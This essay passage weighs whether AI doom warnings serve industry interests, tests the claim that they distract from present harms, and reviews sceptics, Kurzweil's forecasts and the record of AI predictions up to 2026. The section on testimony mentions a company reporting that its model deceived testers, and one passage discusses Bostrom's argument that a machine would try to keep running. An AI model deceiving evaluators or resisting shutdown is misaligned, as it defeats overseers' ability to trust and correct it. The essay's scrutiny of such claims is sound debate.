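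Swoboda and colleagues are less convincing about who gets to advise governments. They point out that academics, politicians and campaigners joined leading scientists and executives in signing a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But signatures are a poor measure of influence, because a minister who reads the statement and wants to know more is likely to call a chief executive. Their better reply is that executives in most industries already have this kind of access because of their wealth, whatever they say about danger.

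### What executives write at length

If the industry used warnings of doom as advertising, they would probably appear in the essays its leaders publish under their own names. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) started with 19 company chiefs and investors and selected 14 texts from 2017 to 2025, two by each of the seven who had written most substantially on the subject. Elon Musk, who has warned about AI for years, was left out because he had published nothing long enough.

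Pérez-Urbina marked sentences that expressed excessive faith in technology, sentences that contradicted it, and the various ways of answering people's worries. The counts per 1,000 words, weighted by 1 or 2, gave each text a "pro" and an "anti" total, and from these came two scores:

adherence = pro − anti

balance = the smaller total ÷ (pro + anti)

A text with a pro total of 10 and an anti total of 5 scores 5 for adherence and 0.33 for balance, where 0.5 means the totals are equal. Pérez-Urbina chose the weights and treats the scores as a guide to closer reading, not as a measure of anyone's beliefs.

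The texts varied widely but on average leaned towards faith in technology. Ten of the 14 described a nearly utopian future and presented technology as the main or inevitable driver of progress. Thirteen admitted some risk, and all 13 then justified it or offered a remedy, most notably more technology. The investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" admitted no risk. The most sceptical text was a 2023 piece on Anthropic's safety policy by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Five of the seven writers expressed more faith in their later text than in their earlier one.

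The scoring is hard to use as a test of the advertising charge because an executive who admits a risk earns points against faith in technology, while under the theory of criti-hype the same sentence would be promotion. The study does show that these writers put paradise first.

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, read two of the same essays much more closely, both from the autumn of 2024: Altman's "The Intelligence Age", about 1,000 words long, and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace", about ten times as long. Barkett finds the same four moves in each. The author disclaims the role of prophet and then prophesies, presents AGI as the next stage of history, concedes risks without letting them alter the conclusion, and makes the company seem indispensable without mentioning that it is a business. Amodei writes that he had previously said little about the benefits of AI because companies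 that talk about them can come across as propagandists. He was worried that his promises, rather than his warnings, would look like advertising.

Two essays of the same kind from the same season are weak evidence for a claim about the whole industry, and Barkett does not test how readers respond. Still, both studies fit a milder version of the charge better than the original claim that extinction itself sells. In the milder version, a seller such as O'Sullivan's reluctant guardian sounds honest by admitting a little danger, which makes the promises that follow easier to believe.

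### Does extinction crowd out everything else?

A second accusation is that such talk distracts from other problems, whatever the speakers' motives. Milton Mueller, who works on technology policy at Georgia Tech, makes it in his Journal of Cyber Policy article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), subtitled "The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". O'Sullivan thinks the debate has abandoned people such as warehouse workers whose handheld devices time their movements, and moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who look at images of child abuse all day so that software can learn to filter them. Seymour adds that employers can use the threat of automation to hold down wages even where no machine can do the job.

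The claim is partly about psychology, and that part can be tested by experiment. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain, and the third 4,800 in the United States. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times to keep the quality of writing the same across groups.

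Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter. The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a scale of 1 to 5. If they also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group.

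| Rating of present harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment. It narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05), and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. The first change in the table is the only clearly significant one, and it goes in the opposite direction. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

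*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from this that the distraction claim is simply untrue. Hoes is more cautious in the University of Zurich's announcement of the results, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. The experiments tested a handful of headlines, not years of them. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk a 9, whereas a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon has to choose between them. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

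On those questions the two sides sometimes cite the same document. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs, so Swoboda and colleagues count it as evidence that extinction had not pushed present harms aside. O'Sullivan replies, in effect, that an order can mention a harm without doing much about it. He is right about this one, whose most forceful duties, such as sharing technical information with the government, fell on the developers of very large models. Trump's administration later replaced the order with one meant to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, and so ended both the measures on present harms and the duties on those developers. If fear of extinction had kept present harms off the agenda, those harms should have received more attention when that fear lost favour in Washington.

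Swoboda and colleagues have a stronger case in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 but vetoed the one about catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly out of concern for the state's AI companies. But lawmakers do get distracted. According to *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), early drafts of the European Union's AI Act treated emotion-reading software mainly as a tool for mass manipulation, and campaigners had to bring the discussion back to the harm such software actually does. A ban aimed at mass manipulation would not have protected people whom the software misjudges in hiring or criminal investigations.

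Where research money goes is harder to settle. O'Sullivan argues that donors close to effective altruism have drawn young researchers towards superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that organisations working on AI ethics have kept their funding. Both can be true, and neither shows what those researchers and donors would have done otherwise.

Campaigners who want AI regulated also have a reason to care who gains from this talk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people and recommends talking about jobs, relationships and mental health, because warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public pressure. A suspicious reader could take this as support for the critics, since a warning that doesn't rouse the public does the companies little harm. But the paper was published ten months before Coxon's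 resignation, and public attention has grown a great deal since.

### The profits of reassurance

Companies can also gain by playing down danger, which has historically been the usual strategy. Swoboda and colleagues give tobacco and energy as examples. They also mention Nick Clegg, who made the distraction argument as president of global affairs at Meta, a company that builds AI. He said that the current problems of AI deserved our full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Andreessen's firm invests in AI, and his manifesto names the precautionary principle as an enemy. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting the authorities to risks. Such agreements would be hard to explain if the company wanted its staff to spread alarm.

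Politicians can also benefit from dismissing fears about AI. On 14 September 2026, the Associated Press reported that Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Trump opposes strict regulation of AI and wants the United States to stay ahead of China, so he would have reason to say this whether or not the fears were justified.

O'Sullivan recounts how OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them along with Altman, and he was soon back in charge. O'Sullivan concludes that AI companies drop their talk of saving humanity once it threatens their profits. I think he means this as a reason to ignore the talk, but it is also a reason to expect that a company would keep building a dangerous system.

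Some of the people who give the warnings have little to gain commercially from doing so. Hinton has left Google, and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, has spent his career at a university and has written about AI systems "going rogue". Independence from the companies does not make them right, and it does not rule out other interests, since scientists enjoy attention and safety organisations need donors. One of Swoboda's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023.

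Critics often ask why executives who believe their own warnings keep building AI. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) answers that commercial competition makes the race very hard to stop, so someone like Musk can sincerely fear AI and still develop it. Seymour regards this reasoning as an excuse. It may be both sincere and an excuse, and we can rarely tell from a speaker's conduct.

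### Testimony and evidence

When we have to take a warning on trust, it is weaker evidence if the speaker stands to gain from it. A resignation is therefore better evidence than an executive's forecast, because the person resigning usually gives something up. But these companies employ thousands of people, and a few will probably become alarmed enough to leave even if the danger is small. Those who stay because they are not worried seldom make the news.

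Readers can assess an argument without trusting the person who makes it. Bostrom's case that a machine with almost any goal would try to keep running is only as strong as its premises, and dismissing it as an attempt to attract donors would be the genetic fallacy again. Anyone can also reanalyse Hoes and Gilardi's results, because they have published their data and code.

Outsiders can only partly check the companies' experiments. When a company reports that its model deceived its testers, outsiders can examine the set-up and ask whether the instructions invited the deception. Often they cannot repeat the experiment, because the model is private or the company has since changed it. Barkett notes that almost no one outside a few firms can see what these systems are able to do. Drug companies also test their own products, and regulators demand the data rather than ignore the trials. Where an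 AI company withholds the model and the records, readers must take its report partly on trust, and its interest in the result still affects how far they can believe it.

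## Overestimating technology and underestimating people

In *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020), Ragnar Fjelland, a philosopher of science at the University of Bergen, compared what AI enthusiasts had promised with what the field had delivered and found a striking gap. He accepts that some of the promises were marketing, and he cites Lanier's view that some believers have found a new religion. But he thinks people also overestimate machines because they underestimate the people they expect machines to replace, a mistake that even those without commercial or religious motives would be prone to make.

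The mistake has three steps:

1. Somebody describes a human activity in a simplified form.
2. A machine performs the simplified version, often very well.
3. People credit the machine with the whole activity.

Fjelland describes a program from the University of Washington that told huskies from wolves with 90 percent accuracy. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in them, and the program was detecting the snow, so it could label those pictures without being able to recognise a wolf. Fjelland presents this as an accident, but the researchers had trained a bad program on purpose to see whether people would notice. He fears that in real cases people won't notice, and will replace something that works well with something worse.

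### Watson in the cancer clinic

In 2011 IBM's computer Watson beat the two best players of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, in which contestants hear an answer and supply the question. Watson had access to 200 million pages of text and won more than three times as much as either opponent. IBM then announced that it would take Watson into medicine. As Fjelland describes the idea, a machine with access to all the medical literature ought to diagnose and treat patients better than any human doctor. This reduces a doctor's work to looking up information.

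MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston tried to build an expert adviser with IBM and shelved it after more than three years. The project cost more than $62.1 million, according to a University of Texas System report cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*. Lynda Chin, who led the project, described its problems to the news site STAT, whose investigation appears in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Her team spent countless hours trying to get Watson to read medical records, which doctors fill with acronyms, shorthand and mistakes. Even if Watson had been able to read them, it would have needed data from far more patients. Chin said that 10,000 people with lung cancer is "still not a very big number" for finding out which patients respond to which treatment.

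IBM developed a separate product, Watson for Oncology, with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. More than 50 hospitals signed up for it, and hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient for Watson products. The treatment recommendations came from a couple of dozen Sloan Kettering doctors, who told the system what they would prescribe for each kind of patient. After nearly six years they had covered seven types of cancer. Watson did not learn from whether patients lived or died. It searched the literature only for background reading to show beside the recommendation, though an IBM executive spoke of the millions of articles and studies inside it.

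Most studies of the product compared its advice with that of local doctors. It agreed with the doctors about 33 percent of the time at a Danish hospital, which decided not to buy it, and up to 96 percent of the time for some cancers elsewhere. Scientific American points out that even high agreement shows only that Watson could apply existing methods. IBM had not completed any studies of how the product affected patients.

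Mark Kris, who led the training at Sloan Kettering, gave an explanation that fits Fjelland's thesis. BigDATAwire (2021) quotes him as saying that the part of an article a doctor uses to change a patient's care may not be the study's main point. Someone who thinks reading means extracting main points will therefore underestimate what doctors do when they read.

Still, Watson fits the three steps imperfectly. Human doctors supplied the product's answers, so it did not do even the simplified version of a doctor's work, and IBM's marketing accounts for a good deal of the failure. LLMs can also now read the kind of shorthand that Chin's team could not get Watson to read, which makes Watson poor evidence about the limits of present machines. The case better shows how little IBM could infer from a quiz win about whether its machine could treat cancer.

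### Google Flu Trends

Google's attempt to track flu is a closer fit, because the machine did perform the simplified task for a while. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but publishes its figures a week or two late. In 2008 Google began estimating the same share from people's searches. Its engineers compared 50 million common queries with 1,152 data points from the CDC, kept the 45 that matched best and built a model from them. *Social media*, an article on tools for outbreak surveillance, puts the system's initially reported accuracy at 97 percent.

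Google Flu Trends compared so many search queries with so few data points that some were bound to track the flu without being related to it. Searches about high-school basketball followed the flu closely because both have their season in winter, and the engineers had to remove them by hand. The remaining model still partly tracked winter rather than flu. When the H1N1 strain arrived in 2009, outside the usual season, the model missed the first wave in the United States, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. Yet Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier open their book *Big Data* with that outbreak as a success for Google's method.

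Google revised the model, but from August 2011 to September 2013 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. In the winter of 2012–13 they reached more than double the CDC's figure and placed the peak three weeks too late. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

Here the simplified description is that tracking a disease means finding numbers that rise and fall with the official ones. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier defended the approach in general, writing that big data is about "what, not why". Fjelland replies that correlations cannot replace knowledge of causes. In tracking flu, for example, someone with a fever and someone who has just watched an alarming news report may search for the same words, and a model that only counts the words can't distinguish between them.

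Google Flu Trends failed less badly than its reputation suggests, however. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) compares Google's estimates with the CDC's provisional figures, which are all that officials have to act on at the time. It uses the mean squared error, which squares each miss before averaging and so penalises large misses heavily. Google's error was about 2.5 times that of the provisional figures outside the winter of 2012–13, and about 33 times in that winter. Adjusting Google's estimates using recent CDC and Google data cut their error by 44 percent overall and by 80 percent in that winter, and made them more accurate than the provisional figures.

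Kandula and Shaman also note that Google's developers had proposed the system as a supplement to the official one. Those who credited it with doing the whole job were mostly admirers. It was useful as a supplement, and adding the adjusted estimates improved forecasts of the following weeks in all but two regions.

### Galileo's mistake, according to Husserl

*Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (Fjelland, 2024) traces the habit of accepting simplified descriptions to the scientific revolution. In 1623 Galileo wrote that the universe is a book in the language of mathematics. He held that size, shape, position, number and motion are real properties of objects because mathematics can describe them, while tastes, smells and colours exist only in the consciousness of a living creature. Descartes added that the laws of mechanics are the laws of nature, which removed any deep difference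 between natural and artificial things. Fjelland calls this view metaphysics, meaning that no experiment established it. The computer has since replaced the clock of Galileo's day as the model for the world.

Fjelland relies on a criticism made by the German philosopher Edmund Husserl. Husserl accepted Galileo's physics, but thought that Galileo and his successors had mistaken a mathematical model of the world for the world itself. The model then displaced what Husserl called the lifeworld, the everyday world in which people see colours, use tools and understand each other. Physics itself depends on the lifeworld, since physicists have to handle instruments, read scales and discuss the results with colleagues.

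Fjelland finds the same mistake in Harari, who argues that if emotions and desires are "no more than biochemical algorithms", computers could decipher them far better than any human. Fjelland answers with a story by the writer Theodore Roszak, in which a skilled psychiatrist works hard to help patients who have terrible nightmares, think of suicide or believe that people are watching them and mean to hurt them. They all get worse. Roszak then reveals that the office is in the Buchenwald concentration camp and the patients are prisoners there. Without knowing that, no one could explain their condition from their brain chemistry.

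The story is effective against Harari's claim about emotions but less effective against machines, because a computer can store the fact that the patients are in a concentration camp and use it in a diagnosis. Fjelland would answer that the computer could not understand the fact, because computers are "not in the world", but that is a separate argument. He also asks how Harari's sentence can be true if it is only the product of chemical algorithms. That objection fails because a pocket calculator's answers are true even though they are entirely the product of electronics.

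Husserl was right that a model leaves things out, but whether that matters depends on what the model is for. A tide table leaves out nearly everything about the sea, yet harbour masters rely on it. An engineer building a machine to outperform people at some task needs only a model good enough for that task, whatever the engineer believes about colours and feelings. Someone who hopes to survive as a computer program has to believe that the program would leave out nothing essential about being that person. Husserl's criticism is therefore a stronger objection to transhumanism than to the claim that machines can equal or exceed human intelligence.

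### How this leads to transhumanism

The New Atlantis essay *Humanism and Transhumanism* connects transhumanism to the idea that a human being is a machine, which the French physician La Mettrie popularised in a 1748 book. This idea is not yet transhumanism, but it "paves the way for it". Once we think of ourselves as machines, ageing and forgetfulness look like design faults, and it is natural to ask for a better model.

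People can believe that the mind is a machine without believing that machines will take over. The New Atlantis takes its example of the machine view from Pinker, who wrote in 2007 that the mind is what the brain does, and that if "soul" means the brain's software, we should say so. Pinker is also one of the best-known sceptics of the idea that machines will seek power.

Transhumanists also need confidence that the better model will arrive soon. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith say that believers in AGI mistakenly extrapolate the last hundred years' pace of innovation into the future of engineering. They add that AI researchers' pride in their discoveries makes the potential for equally significant ones look almost limitless. Both men took part in earlier research that, in their view, disappointed similar hopes. After scientists sequenced the human genome, funders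 paid for huge projects to catalogue proteins and other components of living things, hoping that powerful computers would find cures in the data. After some 20 years, Landgrebe and Smith see few results that matter much for human health.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil has turned the extrapolation into a law. He argues that most long-range forecasts are too timid because people imagine progress as linear, with about as much change in the next decade as in the last one. In his view progress is exponential, because each generation of tools helps to build the next. If computing power P doubles every d years, then after t years it is

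P(t) = P(0) × 2^(t/d)

If computing power doubles every two years, after 20 years it is 1,024 times what it was. Someone who saw the first doubling and expected the same absolute increase every two years would predict only 11 times. Kurzweil adds that the doubling time itself tends to shrink, and that when one kind of hardware reaches its limits another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

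In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045. Fjelland conflates the two predictions by giving 2045 as Kurzweil's date for machines as intelligent as people. Kurzweil expects machine intelligence by 2045 to be about a billion times the combined intelligence of everyone alive in 2005. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* (Sarosiek, 2025) calls that book overly idealistic and says it neglects the ethical, social and existential dilemmas such changes would bring.

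The predicted path from faster chips to eternal life has several steps. Faster computers would let scientists simulate the brain and work out how cells age. Intelligent machines would then design medicines, and later tiny robots that repair the body from inside. People would connect their brains to computers, do more and more of their thinking there, and eventually be able to keep a spare copy of themselves. Anyone alive now would have to survive until the medicines arrive, so Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman wrote a health guide, *Transcend* (2009), with menus, exercises and precise doses of supplements. The New York Review of Books quotes its promise that readers who stay at the cutting edge can "live long enough to live forever".

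Kurzweil's argument is weakest where it moves from computers to human bodies. Between 2005 and 2023, the number of transistors on the most advanced chips grew more than a hundredfold, while life expectancy in the United States rose by less than two years. A fast computer may identify a promising drug in an afternoon, but doctors still have to wait years to see whether the people who take it age more slowly. AI may greatly shorten other parts of the process, but we can't predict by how much from Kurzweil's curve for computing.

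### Copying a brain

The last of Kurzweil's steps is mind uploading, or copying a person's mind into a computer. Scientific American's *Will You Live Forever or until Your Next Software Release* describes the promise as a digital copy of the trillions of connections among the brain's nerve cells. In one much-discussed method, technicians would freeze the brain, analyse it layer by layer, record every neuron and connection, and load the record into a program that simulates how neurons behave. The result is called a whole-brain emulation.

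Landgrebe and Smith gave the subject a chapter called "Digital immortality", which they later said they had included partly as light relief. The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) has one called "Transhumanism, simulation and Uploading". They also raise a serious objection, that an emulation would need a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do, and that nobody can make one for a system so complex. According to Fjelland, they say we cannot model even an archaeon, a primitive single-celled organism in which more than 100,000 biomolecules interact.

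Neuroscientists have meanwhile been mapping the wiring of small brains, and some have tried to simulate them.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system, 1986 | Simulated worms crawl and steer towards food, but show only part of what a real worm does |
| Fruit fly | About 139,000 in the brain | Whole adult brain, 2024, with some 50 million connections | A simple model predicts which neurons respond to sugar and start feeding |
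| Mouse | About 70 million in the brain | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 2025, with some 500 million connections | A model trained on recordings predicts how neurons in the visual cortex respond to new videos |

Researchers have had a map of the worm's wiring for four decades and still cannot reproduce the whole animal, which suggests that a wiring map is not enough. The map shows which neurons touch but not how strongly one affects another, and it leaves out signals that travel as chemicals drifting between cells. In 2023, researchers at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and found that the signals often spread in ways the map would not have predicted.

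The fly model is more encouraging. It uses the same crude electrical rule for every neuron and ignores nearly all the chemistry, yet experiments on real flies largely confirmed its predictions about feeding. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly answer that predicting one reflex is not emulating a fly. But the result shows that a model can be useful even if it omits thousands of kinds of molecule.

Neither result brings a human upload close. A person has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as a fly, and the mapped piece of mouse cortex is about one five-hundredth of a mouse's brain. The mouse model's builders trained an artificial neural network on recordings of mice watching videos, and did not derive it from the wiring map. The model imitates what a small region does, which is far from preserving an individual mouse. Even a perfect copy might not save the person being copied.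 If technicians could copy your brain without destroying it, you would presumably remain in your original body and still die.

### Underestimating machines

Kurzweil's extrapolation has held up better in computing than his critics suggest. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train AI, had 80 billion in 2022. The count doubled about every two years over that period, and anybody who dismissed the trend as naive extrapolation in 1980 would have been wrong for the next four decades. But such trends do end. Processor clock speeds also rose exponentially for decades, and they have increased little since about 2005. Engineers kept improving computers by other means, much as Kurzweil would have predicted, but nobody could have used his law to predict which trend would flatten.

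A machine doesn't have to work as people do to do a job well, just as aeroplanes can fly without flapping their wings. Landgrebe and Smith themselves accept that the program AlphaGo, made by Google's AI company DeepMind, is better than any human at the board game Go, though they deny that it is intelligent. If a future Watson read medical papers quite differently from Kris and its patients lived longer, few of them would object to how it read. The mistake in Fjelland's third step is to credit a machine with a whole activity after seeing it do only part. Testing it on the whole activity would avoid that mistake, and sometimes the machine will pass.

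People underestimate technology too, as Rutherford did when he dismissed atomic power. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) concedes that sceptics have been wrong about breakthroughs from space flight to nanotechnology. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this record doesn't affect their argument, because it is mathematical. The record is relevant to Fjelland, who counted DeepMind among the failures. His 2020 paper listed the company's losses, which had reached $572 million in 2018, and quoted a critic who doubted that what worked for Go would work for problems such as cancer and clean energy. That November, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins so accurately that many biologists considered a 50-year-old problem largely solved, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry.

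Risk proponents can also give up uploading and immortality without weakening their case. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) restates Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, which depends on neither. Brain emulation would matter to that argument only if there were no other way to build an AGI, which Landgrebe and Smith maintain as part of their mathematical argument. AI companies are trying another way by training LLMs on text. If they succeed and uploading proves impossible, people will have to live alongside superintelligent machines without being able to become one.

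## How past predictions about AI turned out

People have been predicting when AI would reach particular milestones since the 1950s, and many of the predicted dates have passed. For decades, enthusiasts expected human-level machines far too soon. Sceptics did little better when they named specific things machines would not do, and in the past few years most forecasters have underestimated AI's progress.

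### Chess by 1967, everything by 1985

In 1957 Herbert Simon, an American founder of AI, gave a lecture that he and his colleague Allen Newell published the next year. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. In 1965 Simon predicted that "within twenty years" machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

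IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after Simon's forecast instead of ten. A year earlier, a program at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago had proved the Robbins conjecture, which algebraists had failed to settle since the 1930s. Simon's larger forecast has still not come true, since no machine can do a plumber's job.

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, which funded AI research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field. In his 1973 report, Lighthill mentioned letters from respected scientists who thought an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and expected machines to exceed human intelligence by 2000. He found that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He attributed much of this failure to the combinatorial explosion. A program that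 searches through possible plans may do well on a small problem, but with ten options at each step, there are 1,000 possible plans of three steps and 100 billion billion of twenty. Britain then stopped supporting AI research at most of its universities.

Elon Musk told the New York Times in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. He was wrong. By July 2025 AI systems could beat most people at mathematics and programming, but they still failed at many ordinary office tasks. He also said that things would get "unstable or weird", but that prediction is too vague to check.

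In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) used 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each dated prediction to a single year and measured how far ahead that was from when the prediction was made. More than a third of these predictions put human-level AI between 15 and 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Predictions whose dates had already passed looked much like those still pending.

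Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts predicted the same dates as everyone else, but Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts later traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala accepted her correction. The rest of their work is a good reason to distrust anyone who says "in about twenty years" without explaining why. It cannot show that human-level AI is far off, because if such AI ever arrives, people who made that prediction twenty years earlier will have been right.

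### Limits that fell

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote scornfully in 1965 about how badly computers played chess, and a program beat him two years later. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, examined some 200 million positions a second and could only play chess. Hofstadter overestimated what chess requires, and so did anyone who expected a chess champion to be a big step towards general intelligence.

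Go seemed harder for computers than chess, because a typical position allows about 250 moves, against about 35 in chess. After Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a Go enthusiast, said it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at Go. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in 2016, 19 years after Deep Blue's victory.

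Predictions about machine conversation are much older. Descartes argued in 1637 that no machine could arrange words to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. Turing disagreed, and predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 a computer would fool an average questioner at least 30 percent of the time in a five-minute test.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a stricter version of the Turing test with 284 participants, some of them students in San Diego and the rest recruited online. Each questioner exchanged text messages with a person and a machine simultaneously for five minutes, then said which was the person. If questioners could not tell the two apart, they would pick the machine half the time. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time when the researchers instructed it to play a shy young person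 who knew internet slang, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56 percent of the time with the same instructions. Without those instructions, the two models scored 36 and 38 percent respectively.

Turing's prediction came true about 25 years later than he expected. Descartes was wrong, though five minutes of small talk is an easy test of his claim. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's remarks into questions, won 23 percent of its games. GPT-4o, which was far more capable but was not given a character to play, won 21 percent.

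### Mathematics in 2026

Research mathematics was a more serious obstacle. In March 2026 Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said people prized problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure a solution would require a new kind of mathematics or an unsuspected connection between existing kinds. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes his remark in its account of what happened eight months later.

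The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library ran the proof through several independent checkers and certified it the next day. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines.

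An OpenAI model had proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in October. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says he had never expected to see even that in his lifetime, and that the full proof was "several orders of magnitude more shocking". According to the same article, people have used AI to solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September.

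Two of the others are also central to their fields. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result settles several other famous questions, including how little room one needs to turn a needle around in any number of dimensions. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The question had been open since the late 1970s. A computer can find the determinant of a large table of numbers quickly. The permanent adds up the same products without the determinant's minus signs, and the proofs show that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications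 can compute it.

Forecasters had expected to wait much longer. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about the Millennium Problems, seven famous mathematical questions, one of which mathematicians had already solved. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts took part, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives their median probability that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040 as 60 percent. About a year later, an OpenAI model solved another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem on the flow of fluids, and the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

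On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people answered a stricter question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), and their median date was December 2035. The AI must work independently, and the proof must appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The Riemann proof may not count. In his announcement, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he had the idea of combining two lines of thought and that Claude "far outpaced" him only near the end.

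### The 2022 tournament

The fairest test of forecasters uses questions written before anyone knew the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute ran such a test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that the institute invited experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", who had proved unusually accurate about world events over short periods. The 169 participants forecast alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasons. They earned rewards for persuading others as well as for accuracy.

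By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Four of them concerned AI benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
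| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 by solving five of the six problems. Even people who feared AI had not expected this so soon. Before the tournament, Yudkowsky had put the chance of an olympiad gold by the end of 2025 at a little over 16 percent, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who now sits on OpenAI's board, had put it at 8 percent.

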